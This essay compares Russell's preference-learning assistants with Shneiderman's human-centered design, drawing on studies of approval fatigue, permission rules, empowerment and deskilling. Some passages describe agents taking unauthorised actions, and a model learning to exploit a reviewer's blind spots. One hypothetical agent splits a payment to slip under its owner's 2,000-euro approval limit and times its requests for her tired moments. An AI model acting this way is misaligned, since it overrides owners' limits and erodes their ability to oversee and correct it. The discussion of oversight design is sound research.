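Coding agents commonly ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose a developer receives 200 requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. If reading each one carefully takes 15 seconds, she has to spend more than four hours a week to find a single dangerous command. Many people would decide that this was a poor use of their time, and they might be right until a dangerous command they approved caused harm.

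Anthropic also arranged a more direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time overall, with a rate of about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure, because most testers did not refuse the command even early in a session.

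The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and because they weren't working on their own projects, they may have cared less about damage than a developer with years of work on her computer would. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated reviewer, which checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Still, people would have to catch such commands several times as often at home as in the test to stop even half of them. If the person in the hotel example approved every good booking but caught only 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, asking would be worth about 1 point more than booking outright, compared with 8 points more if the person never made mistakes.

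Developers report similar behaviour. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the careful reviewers may assume that checking the code is enough, but an agent can delete data, or expose a password by reading the file that contains it, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

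Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. The sample was not representative, and the survey relied on developers' own accounts of their behaviour.

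As people gain experience with AI agents, they delegate more but also interrupt more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent work without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions the figure was above 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 per cent of work steps. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That could be better supervision than approving every step, but only if users notice the problems. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the data don't include silent errors that nobody interrupted.

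Supervising agents is also tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers agreed that agents reduced their workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. About 69 per cent agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produced.

These habits are also a problem for Russell's programme. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the person may just be tired. If a user hurriedly approved a hundred deletions of old files, an assistant that learned from behaviour without allowing for fatigue would infer that the user wanted old files deleted, and would stop asking.

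### Controls that do not need constant attention

In 2026 AI laboratories reported that agents had taken actions they were not authorised to take, and that people had discovered this only afterwards. Shneiderman's side can answer that this is a reason for better design, as the 737 MAX crashes were. A company that interrupts a developer hundreds of times with similar questions has designed a bad interface, and her failure to read them all is weak evidence about what a good interface could do.

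Anthropic's data give this reply some support. Its users reject only 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Plans arrive less often, and the developer can judge them because she knows what she wants done. She may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach, so a rejection does not always mean that she has caught an error. Still, the figure suggests that people will think about a question if it is worth their time.

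Many of Shneiderman's safeguards also work while nobody is watching. If a developer gives an agent a copy of the customer database, a careless approval can't destroy the original. She can also block the agent from sending anything outside the company. A log lets her find out on Friday what the agent did on Tuesday and change its permissions for the following week. In Shneiderman's terms, she has moved her control to a longer time frame. Bainbridge proposed similar measures for factories. She would have a process shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. She thought nobody should build a process that can fail within seconds if no reliable automatic response exists and failure would be unacceptable.

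Many developers don't use these safeguards. In the same survey, 53 per cent restricted what their agents could access and only 20 per cent logged or audited their actions. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for firmer limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Developers who inspected a *diff*, which shows exactly which lines changed, also less often approved four risky types of action without close review than other developers. They may simply be more careful, but a diff does give them something specific to check.

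Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested limits that people set on an AI agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. A second group decided only the cases that an AI reviewer passed on. The third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind of action, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

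| | Approved every action | AI reviewer chose what to ask | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. People who were asked to approve every action let through only 40 per cent. Perhaps those with rules assumed they had already dealt with the danger.

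However, the "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, without anyone having to pay attention. People set only 16 of these rules, and they had good reason to hesitate, because the assigned task required some spending, sending and deleting. A ban on spending, for example, would have blocked the ride to the airport that the user had asked for. Ten of the 16 rules banned reading private information, the only category the task never required. A useful spending limit would have to separate requested spending from unrequested spending, so the software would need some information about what the user wants.

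Yan assigned people to groups at random at first but later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules, which weakens the comparison. Unrequested actions also aren't always unwelcome, since 30 of the 34 people who had to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

Limits can also be much looser than they look. According to Anthropic, 43 per cent of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent have rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files, send them elsewhere or change settings, so such a rule permits nearly everything. A designer could instead control the effects of any program by deciding which files and networks it can reach. Yan also built software that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, the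 software failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked.

Anthropic says that the paid testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while its automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands and did not get worse over a session. If independent tests confirm anything like this difference, it will be hard to defend asking a person to approve each command as the main safeguard. The reviewer could be seen as a kind of interlock, but nobody can list the commands that a language model will let through, whereas engineers know exactly what makes a landing-gear sensor block reverse thrust. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

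### Supervisors who know less than the machine

Companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. Bainbridge considered this irony more serious than the operator's failing attention. A computer may weigh more factors than the operator can, and do it faster, so she can't verify each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should prevail when she and the computer disagree. Bainbridge called checking such a system an impossible task, and the rule Xu favours, that people keep the final decision, doesn't make it easier.

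A designer could make the computer work at a pace and by methods that people can follow. Bainbridge recommended this wherever an operator has to monitor the details of the computer's decisions, and she accepted that it might be less efficient. For an AI agent, it could mean solving a problem in a familiar way even when a faster but stranger solution exists. As the machine becomes more capable, its unfamiliar methods get better, and its owner gives up more by forbidding them.

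People can sometimes supervise a machine that is more capable than they are, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't find the way out of a maze can still follow a marked route and see whether it reaches the exit. A programmer can test code that she couldn't have written, provided that she knows what to test for. A proposed reform of a school system is much harder to check, because its results may take ten years to appear and would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Whether users can keep control of more capable machines therefore depends partly on how many important tasks have answers that are easy to check, and on whether designers can make the answers to other tasks easier to check.

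Researchers could test this by planting errors in the work of progressively stronger agents and measuring whether supervisors catch fewer of them as the agents become more capable than they are. If good tools kept the detection rate steady on tasks the supervisors could not do themselves, that would be evidence that the human-centered programme scales. The existing experiments mostly cover easier conditions, in which participants could probably have done much of the work themselves, or at least understood it, and they still missed many errors.

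Limits on an agent's actions can work even if the supervisor doesn't understand its reasoning. An agent without access to a bank account cannot empty it, however clever its plan. But the designer still has to foresee which actions could do harm, and a more capable agent may find harmful combinations of permitted actions. This problem resembles Russell's complaint about incomplete objectives. Listing a few things a machine must never touch is easier than listing everything people want, but the list gets longer as people give the machine more to do. Logs help only when people can understand them and the damage can still be repaired.

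All these safeguards are much less reliable if the machine has learned to get past them, which could happen without anyone intending it. A reviewer who misses silent defects approves flawed code as well as sound code. If developers train a model on her approvals, they reward it for both, and a capable model might learn which kinds of defect she overlooks. She would see no warning in the interface, because the work would look finished and pass the visible checks.

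## Is the benefit a satisfied preference or a more capable person?

People who can no longer do a job will struggle to check a machine that does it for them, which is a reason for both programmes to preserve people's skills. Shneiderman also values skill for its own sake. He counts self-efficacy, mastery, creativity and responsibility among the goals of design, so a tool that finishes the job but leaves its user less able has failed at part of its purpose. Russell's machine is guided only by human preferences, so mastery counts only if someone wants it.

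Many people want to do some things themselves. Hikers walk up mountains that have cable cars, and few crossword solvers would want a machine to fill in the grid. Russell can easily account for this, since a hiker can prefer a future in which she walks to the summit to one in which a cable car carries her there. The two programmes therefore disagree less often than their stated goals suggest.

### A student with homework due in the morning

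It is eleven at night, and Maya has a chemistry problem due at nine tomorrow. She wants the answer now, but she also wants to be able to solve such problems herself by June, when she must take an exam without an AI assistant. Her assistant can show her the full solution, or give her a hint and let her work.

Suppose the solution is worth 10 to Maya tonight and the hint only 4, because the hint would keep her up for another hour. The hint also teaches her something, and θ is what that will be worth to her later. The hint is better for her if 4 + θ is more than 10, which means θ is above 6. If she hopes to study medicine and θ is 15, the hint is worth 19 to her and the solution 10. Russell's assistant should then give the hint because she would prefer the future in which she can do chemistry, and Shneiderman's designer would favour it because it builds mastery.

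The assistant could still get this wrong. If Maya presses "show solution" every night for two weeks, an assistant that assumes her clicks show what she wants will conclude that θ is below 6. But on a Sunday afternoon, when she is less tired, she might say she wants to learn. An assistant of Russell's kind would have to allow for her tiredness when it interprets her clicks, while a designer could let her choose on Sunday to get only hints until Thursday. In both cases her considered choice overrides her late-night one, and someone has to judge that it deserves more weight.

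Suppose the course is compulsory, the exam is easy, and Maya will never use chemistry again. She says so on Sunday as well as at eleven at night, and she will still think so at forty. If θ is 1, the solution scores 10 and the hint scores 5, so Russell's assistant should show her the solution unless her teacher's preferences change the result. A designer who values mastery still has some reason to give the hint. But the same designer wants users to be in control, which is a reason to give Maya a button for the solution. The designer could compromise by offering the hint first and keeping the solution one click away.

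So the real disagreement is about people who understand the choice and still don't want to become more capable. A defender of mastery could say that someone who has never been good at anything difficult doesn't know what she is missing. A defender of preferences could answer that hardly anyone today can shoe a horse, and nobody thinks they are worse off for it. That answer is convincing for shoeing horses and probably for chemistry, but less so for reading or weighing an argument, because people use those skills to work out what they want.

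### When everyone stops practising

In *Human Compatible*, Russell worries about dependence on a larger scale. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning what earlier generations knew and passing it on. They had to, because civilisation would otherwise have stopped working. If machines can run it, people lose much of the practical reason to learn. Russell mentions E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground in the care of a machine they no longer know how to repair.

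Russell thinks the remedy is cultural rather than technical, and that people will have to place more value on autonomy and ability. This is a significant concession, because his machine serves the preferences people already have and so cannot be relied on to make them care more about their abilities. If it set out to change their preferences, it would be doing something like what he objects to in social media algorithms, even if the change was good.

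A society can also lose skills that its members want it to keep. Suppose a city has 100 engineers who can run the water system by hand, and it needs at least five of them in case the software fails. Staying in practice takes a tedious week every year. Every engineer wants the city to have five people in practice, but would rather someone else gave up the week. If each engineer has a personal assistant that arranges the year to suit her, all 100 may skip the practice. An assistant that weighed the preferences of everyone in the city would pay five engineers to stay in practice. Russell's objection to machines that serve only their owners applies here.

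### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues at Berkeley (2020) tried to avoid the choice between guessing what a person wants and deciding what is good for her. The assistant in their paper, *AvE*, is designed to increase what she can bring about, and it leaves the goal to her. *AvE* compares a robot that carries someone down a blocked hallway with one that moves the obstacles so that she can walk. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original paper about assistance games.

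The quantity their assistant tries to increase is *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next. For a person in state s who takes a sequence of actions A and ends up in state S_T after T steps, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s), where I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)

The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. H is *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Two equally likely results have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have 3 bits. The first H measures how varied the results can be, and the second, which is subtracted, measures the variation that her actions do not explain. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

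Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. With every door shut, she can only stay where she is, so she has one possible result and log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. Opening B gives her two possible results, or 1 bit. Opening C as well gives her three, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A and D adds no empowerment, because neither takes her anywhere new.

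The subtraction matters when actions are unreliable. Suppose a faulty wheelchair takes its user to one of four rooms at random, whichever button she presses. The room she ends up in has 2 bits of entropy whether or not her action is known, so the subtraction gives an empowerment of zero, reflecting her lack of control over where she goes.

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person who was trying to reach a goal. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. One kind of assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements, and another tried to increase the person's empowerment. The results below are for 100 trials in which the person started in the centre with a block on each side.

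| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference was faster when the assistant started with a short list of possible goals that included the right one. When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information about her goal, and both stayed there until time ran out. An assistant that was trying to increase her options would have moved the block.

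Du and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. The game is very difficult, and the copilot could not see the landing site. Participants landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that also received a reward for empowerment. True empowerment was too slow to calculate, so the researchers used a rough substitute, the variety of positions the craft could reach. The second copilot steadied and slowed the craft. Participants said it made parts of the task easier, but their comments suggest they had less control over the sideways thrusters. They also gave it higher ratings for control, 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, though the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

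### Empowerment in a larger kitchen

Counting reachable states becomes impractical in larger worlds. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore train neural networks to estimate how much a person's present action reveals about later states. They also change the quantity. Their *effective empowerment* is

E = E[Σ γ^t I(a^H_t; s⁺ | s_t)]

where a^H_t is what the person does at step t, s⁺ is a state drawn from the future, and γ gives less weight to later steps. Du's measure covers the best use the person could make of her actions, while this one covers how she actually behaves. An option she never uses adds nothing. This keeps the assistant from preparing for things nobody does, but it could also lead the assistant to neglect an ability that the person has not yet tried to develop.

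Myers and colleagues prove a connection between this quantity and what the person wants. If J is the reward she obtains on average and β is again the reliability of her choices, then for an assistant that looks far enough ahead

√E ≤ (β/e) J

where the e on the right is the constant 2.718. Increasing her empowerment therefore raises the minimum her average reward can be. However, the average is over every goal she might have, and the proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world. It also assumes that she could eventually reach any state. Real goals are more concentrated. A cook wants soup in a bowl and has no use for most of the other places the soup could go. The theorem is reassuring if an assistant knows nothing about its user, but it says little about how well the assistant serves one person with one goal.

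Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, the cooking game used in the experiments on controllable partners. It helped a simulated cook that had learned from recordings of people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward. The empowering assistant also scored highest in the other two kitchens, where the one that inferred rewards did about as well as random movement. The empowering assistant therefore outperformed a weak form of inference, and the Minecraft experiment suggests that better forms exist. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people.

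### When more options are not better

An assistant that tries to keep a person's options open can get in the way once she has made up her mind. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but no one would want an assistant to discourage them. Most commitments, such as taking a job or signing a lease, mean giving up alternatives for something the person values more. In the spacecraft study, the goal was to land, but the copilot that put too much weight on empowerment kept the craft hovering, because a craft in the air can still go anywhere.

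Options can also be temptations. Maya might do better in June if she could not see the solutions at eleven at night, and she might choose to block them herself. An assistant that considered only the options she had that night would oppose the block.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether options matter. Suppose a hospital patient's assistant can offer her either a choice of eight television channels or a choice between sleeping in the ward and sleeping at home. The channels give her 3 bits and the choice of where to sleep gives her 1, so the assistant would offer the channels. A designer could restrict the calculation to results that people care about, but would then need to know something about their preferences, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

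*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) demonstrates that an assistant that increases its user's options can reduce a bystander's. Without the assistant, the bystander's actions lead to many different futures, but once the assistant has learned to help its user, they all lead to the same one. As a simple example, a robot could clear boxes from its owner's hallway by stacking them against her neighbour's door. Myers and colleagues add that someone could reverse the sign of the objective and build a machine that reduces an opponent's power.

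Extra options are most useful when an assistant can't tell what a person wants and she can easily ignore the options she doesn't need. When the assistant in the grid cleared a path to the wrong place, the person lost only a few steps. If she has a clear goal and must give up other options to reach it, it works better for the assistant to infer the goal or ask her about it. Du and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and hope to combine the two methods.

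Despite its name, empowerment is also a poor substitute for mastery. With a good assistant, Maya can get the answer to any problem in the book by typing its number. She is highly empowered by this measure, but in the exam she has only what she has learned. A designer could try to increase the empowerment she would have without the assistant. That would be closer to what Shneiderman values, but someone would need to test people after taking the assistant away. Neither Du and colleagues nor Myers and colleagues did this, so the 33 per cent is what people achieved with the copilot's help and doesn't show whether they had become better pilots.

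### Fitting the system to the salesperson

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: A Field Experiment* (Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real jobs about whether attention to the user helps. The researchers studied sales staff at a multinational pharmaceutical company that was introducing an AI system. They used a psychological theory to classify the staff as "adaptors", who like to improve established ways of working, or "innovators", who like to replace them. One group worked as usual, another got the standard version of the system, and a third got a version tailored to each person's style. The researchers tailored work procedures, training, incentives and how much authority the person had over decisions.

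The Stockholm School of Economics, in *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*, gives the main results.

| | Tailored | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with doctors and other decision-makers | +40% | −20% |
| Sales | +16% | −20% |

If both sales figures are relative to the group that worked as usual, the tailored group sold 45 per cent more than the group with the standard system. Its advantage grew over time. Krakowski and colleagues found signs that the standard system confused people about their roles. The University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction* (2025) adds that tailoring led staff to use the system more, which explains part of the gain.

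This strongly supports the human-centered view that a company cannot simply install AI and expect people to benefit. It is weaker support for any particular design, because the researchers changed four things together, and better incentives can raise sales without any AI. They also matched each person's decision-making authority to their style, which suggests that giving everyone as much control as possible would not have been the best policy.

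The experiment also measured sales, which were what the company wanted. Higher sales may have pleased the staff, particularly if they earned commission, but the results don't show whether they preferred the new arrangement or became better at selling. If the company had removed the system after a year, the tailored group might have kept its lead or done worse than the people who had worked as usual throughout. The sales figures also don't show whether the extra drugs were good for the patients.

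### Better than alone, but worse than the best

People usually do better with AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

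On average, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from the same laboratory illustrate the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. With the hotel reviews, listening to the AI made people much more accurate, but together they still got about 40 fewer reviews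 right per 1,000 than the AI did alone.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems they examined, the person made the final decision. Xu recommends this rule, but in these experiments it reduced accuracy whenever the AI was the better judge. Adding explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided a task between the person and the AI in advance, which is closer to how a phone camera works. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but with so few results the difference could be chance. Combinations also did better than either alone, on average, in tasks that involved making something, such as text or images. That difference could be chance too, but the results were significantly better than in tasks that involved choosing between options.

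The experiments are old by AI standards, and AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks. If the pattern has held, keeping a person in charge reduces accuracy more than it did in 2023. Someone who only wants to know which hotel reviews are fake should leave the job to the software, while someone who wants to judge for herself might give up four percentage points of accuracy to do so. Russell's assistant could respect either preference.

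These figures also describe a single occasion. People who can correct an AI's mistakes about birds must first have learned about birds. If beginners let software do the classifying from the start, fewer of them may learn enough to reach 90 per cent together with an AI, even though every beginner did better with help than without it.

### After the help ends

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) measured both students' performance with help and their later ability. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in three groups. One group had only their notes and textbook, another had a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had a version that used teachers' advice to give hints and avoid giving away the answer. The students then took an exam without AI.

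| | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

Each figure is relative to the students who had no chatbot. Maya's assistant faces the same choice between a solution and a hint, and the results favour the hint. But the students given hints, who had more than doubled their practice scores, did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI. The users of the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. This is a problem for an assistant that tries to serve a student's wish to learn, because the student may report that all is well while falling behind.

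The study covered a few practice sessions, so its results may not apply to a whole school year. It also tested beginners, who had not yet acquired the skill, whereas experienced people may lose a skill they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations in which doctors worked without the software. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent in the months afterwards.

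A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients. However, the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The result also does not imply that the centres should remove the software. If it helps doctors find more growths and is nearly always running, patients may be better off overall. The loss of skill would harm them when the software failed, or if it were bad at recognising some kind of growth that doctors could once find unaided.

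Working with AI does not always have this effect. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science* describes two cases in which people kept doing part of the thinking. In the first, Te'eni and colleagues (2025) built a system in which people and a learning algorithm sorted messages from online forums about drug trafficking and hacking. The people and the algorithm gave each other feedback, and both became better at the task over eight rounds. In the second, investors received an alert from a robo-advisor when their portfolios drifted too far from their targets. They became more attentive to such drift and earned higher returns, and letting them keep the final decision cost very little.

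Together, these studies are good evidence that AI can improve people's performance without improving their ability to do the work alone, and that it sometimes reduces that ability. They are much weaker evidence about what happens over several years. A company that measures output only while its employees are using AI would not notice a loss of skill until they had to work without it.

None of the studies compares the two programmes directly. A school could give some students an assistant that infers how much each of them wants to learn, and give others one that lets them choose between hints and solutions. It could test them all without AI at the end of the year and again a year later. It should also ask them at the start and end of the year how much they care about the subject. Suppose one group lost the ability to do chemistry and stopped wanting it. Their assistant would have failed them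 by Shneiderman's goals. It would have served them well by the preferences they had at the end of the year, but not by those they had at the start.

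## How the two programmes can be combined

A school could use one assistant that both infers how much a student wants to learn and lets her pick hints or solutions. There are three general proposals for combining the programmes. The first is to treat human-centered AI as an informal description of what the assistance game makes precise. The second is to put a machine of Russell's kind behind an interface of Shneiderman's kind. The third and most ambitious is to design the machine and the interface together, on the view that a person's preferences reach the machine through the interface.

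### Writing human-centered aims into the game

The first proposal follows from Russell's remark to HIIT that his group was giving human-centered AI a technical meaning. The assistance game can include more of Shneiderman's programme than its usual examples show. The machine can ask a question as one of its actions, and the question's value comes from the person's reply. To include an undo button, a modeller adds an action for the person and sets the transition probabilities so that this action restores an earlier state. An override is an action by the person after which the machine's actions have no effect.

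Designers can also use the game to estimate the value of such a button. Suppose an assistant's action gains its user 10 in 80% of cases and loses her 30 in the rest, so it is worth 2 on average. If she notices three-quarters of the mistakes and can undo them, losing only 2 each time, the action is worth 6.2, so the button adds 4.2. But the share of mistakes she notices has to be measured by watching people use the button, which is the kind of research human-centered designers do.

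The reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) can also represent a person's wish to do something themselves, such as the hiker's wish to walk to the summit, because it depends on who does what as well as on the result.

Legal responsibility is harder to include. A modeller could add the company that sold the machine as a third player and subtract fines from the company's payoff. This would help predict whether the company tests its product properly, but a contract or a court would still have to determine who pays when a gardening robot digs up a neighbour's hedge.

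Independent oversight raises a different problem, because the game takes the machine's prior as given, and an auditor's job includes checking whether that prior is any good. If the modeller made the auditor another player, someone would still have to check the larger model. The reduction therefore works for much of the interface but leaves out the institutions that Shneiderman relies on when the interface fails.

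### A definition from the human-centered side

*On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, by Luciano Serafini and colleagues, starts instead from human-centered AI (HCAI). It defines an HCAI agent by its observations, its actions, the explanations it gives, the requirements people place on it, and the internal models it uses to make decisions. A formal requirement is a mathematical or logical expression that can be used to test unambiguously whether the agent and its surroundings comply. An explanation has to be understandable and acceptable to its recipient, so one that satisfies an engineer may not satisfy a customer.

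The definition also rules out full autonomy. People must always be able to intervene, and the agent must be able to detect that they want to. In the off-switch game, a machine lets people stop it because it is uncertain about what they want. Serafini and colleagues instead require the agent to allow intervention, citing the European Commission's ethics guidelines. This requirement has the advantage of still applying when the machine is confident about what people want, but the definition gives the agent no reason of its own to comply, so engineers have to enforce it.

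They also say that an agent's goals should not conflict with those of the people around it, but they don't say how the agent would find out what people's goals are. To illustrate how hard it is to say which actions are relevant to people, they describe a household robot that recharges from the home's solar battery and leaves too little power to cook dinner. A robot in an assistance game could approach this problem by weighing its need for power against the chance that someone wants to cook.

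A designer could use both ideas by having the machine maximise expected reward among the policies that meet the requirements:

max_{π ∈ C} E[R_θ(π)]

Here π is a policy and C is the set of policies that comply. If the machine's model is correct, the restriction can lower the expected reward but cannot raise it. The restriction is meant to limit the damage when the model is wrong.

### Inference inside, controls outside

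Most software that learns about its users already follows the second proposal, in that it learns out of sight and gives people a separate set of controls. Raees and colleagues found only a handful of studies in which users could modify the AI's internal workings. Combining hidden learning with separate controls is close to what Shneiderman calls a compromise design. He accepted something like it in 1997, when he agreed that software could adapt in the background as a car engine does.

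It works well when the hidden part cannot affect the controls. A phone's software may misjudge the light, but it can't stop the photographer from deleting the picture. An agent that acts for its user over several weeks has more opportunities to affect the controls. For example, an agent might pay a firm's invoices and earn reward in training for paying them on time. The owner has to approve any payment above 2,000 euros, and she often takes days. The agent may learn that it can pay a 3,000-euro bill immediately by splitting it into two payments of 1,500. It may also learn that she approves requests fastest at six on a Friday evening. She would then have lost control of large payments, even though the approval screen, the log and the stop button all worked as designed.

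*AssistanceZero* mentions a similar danger. To make learning easier for one of their less successful Minecraft assistants, the researchers rewarded it only for its own actions. They warn that this could give an assistant an incentive to prevent the person from acting so that it could act instead, but they don't report that this happened. A shared reward removes the incentive, because a correct block counts the same whoever places it.

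The agent's objective therefore has to fit the external controls on it. An agent of Russell's kind would take the 2,000-euro limit as evidence that the owner wants to see large payments, and would not split the bill. But engineers could not be sure that it had understood her, so the bank should also cap the total that any supplier can receive in a week without her approval. The cap works even if the agent has misunderstood her, but the agent's understanding still matters because it leads the agent to avoid tricks that nobody thought to block.

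### When to act, ask or wait

The third proposal has a precedent from 1999. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research responded to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes by arguing that researchers should combine automation with direct manipulation from the start. His example was LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email.

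When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that she wanted to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of which were relevant to a calendar. It could then wait, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The expected utility of acting is

p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)

where u(A, G) is the value of acting when she has the goal and u(A, ¬G) the value of acting when she doesn't. The program works out the same sum for asking and waiting, then picks the option with the highest total.

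For example, suppose opening the calendar saves her 20 seconds if she wants it and wastes 10 if she doesn't, and answering a question takes her 4 seconds. If p is the probability that she wants it, acting saves an average of 30p − 10 seconds compared with waiting, and asking saves 20p − 4. LookOut should wait when p is below 20 per cent, ask when it is between 20 and 60 per cent, and act when it is higher.

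These thresholds depend on the interface and on what the user is doing. If she is concentrating on something else and an unwanted window wastes 30 seconds of her time, LookOut should act without asking only if p is above 87 per cent. On a larger screen, the same window might cover nothing she needs and waste only 5 seconds. Asking is then never better than opening the calendar and letting her close it. Designers can therefore remove the need for some questions by making mistakes quick to dismiss.

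Horvitz also found that the longer a message was, the longer people looked at it before they wanted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing.

The choice resembles the one in the off-switch game, except that Horvitz includes the drawback of interrupting the user to ask from the start. He also let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves, so someone who hated interruptions could say so without waiting for the program to infer it. Fixed thresholds also help with one of Shneiderman's worries. If the program adjusts the thresholds for how busy a user seems, she may find it hard to predict when it will act by itself.

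*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant called Gumbo that applies the rule with language models. Gumbo monitors a user's screen and records what it infers about the user, with a confidence score for each statement. In one case it inferred from a wedding invitation that the user needed a suit, and it searched for rentals within his budget. It takes such steps only if they have no irreversible side effects, so it would not have ordered the suit.

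Gumbo makes a suggestion when the chance that the user will value it exceeds

C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

where B is the benefit of a useful suggestion, C_FP the cost of an unwanted one and C_FN the cost of missing a useful one. In practice this let too many suggestions through. The rule judges each one separately, but a tenth suggestion in the same minute is more annoying than the first. Shaikh and colleagues therefore added a limit of one per minute.

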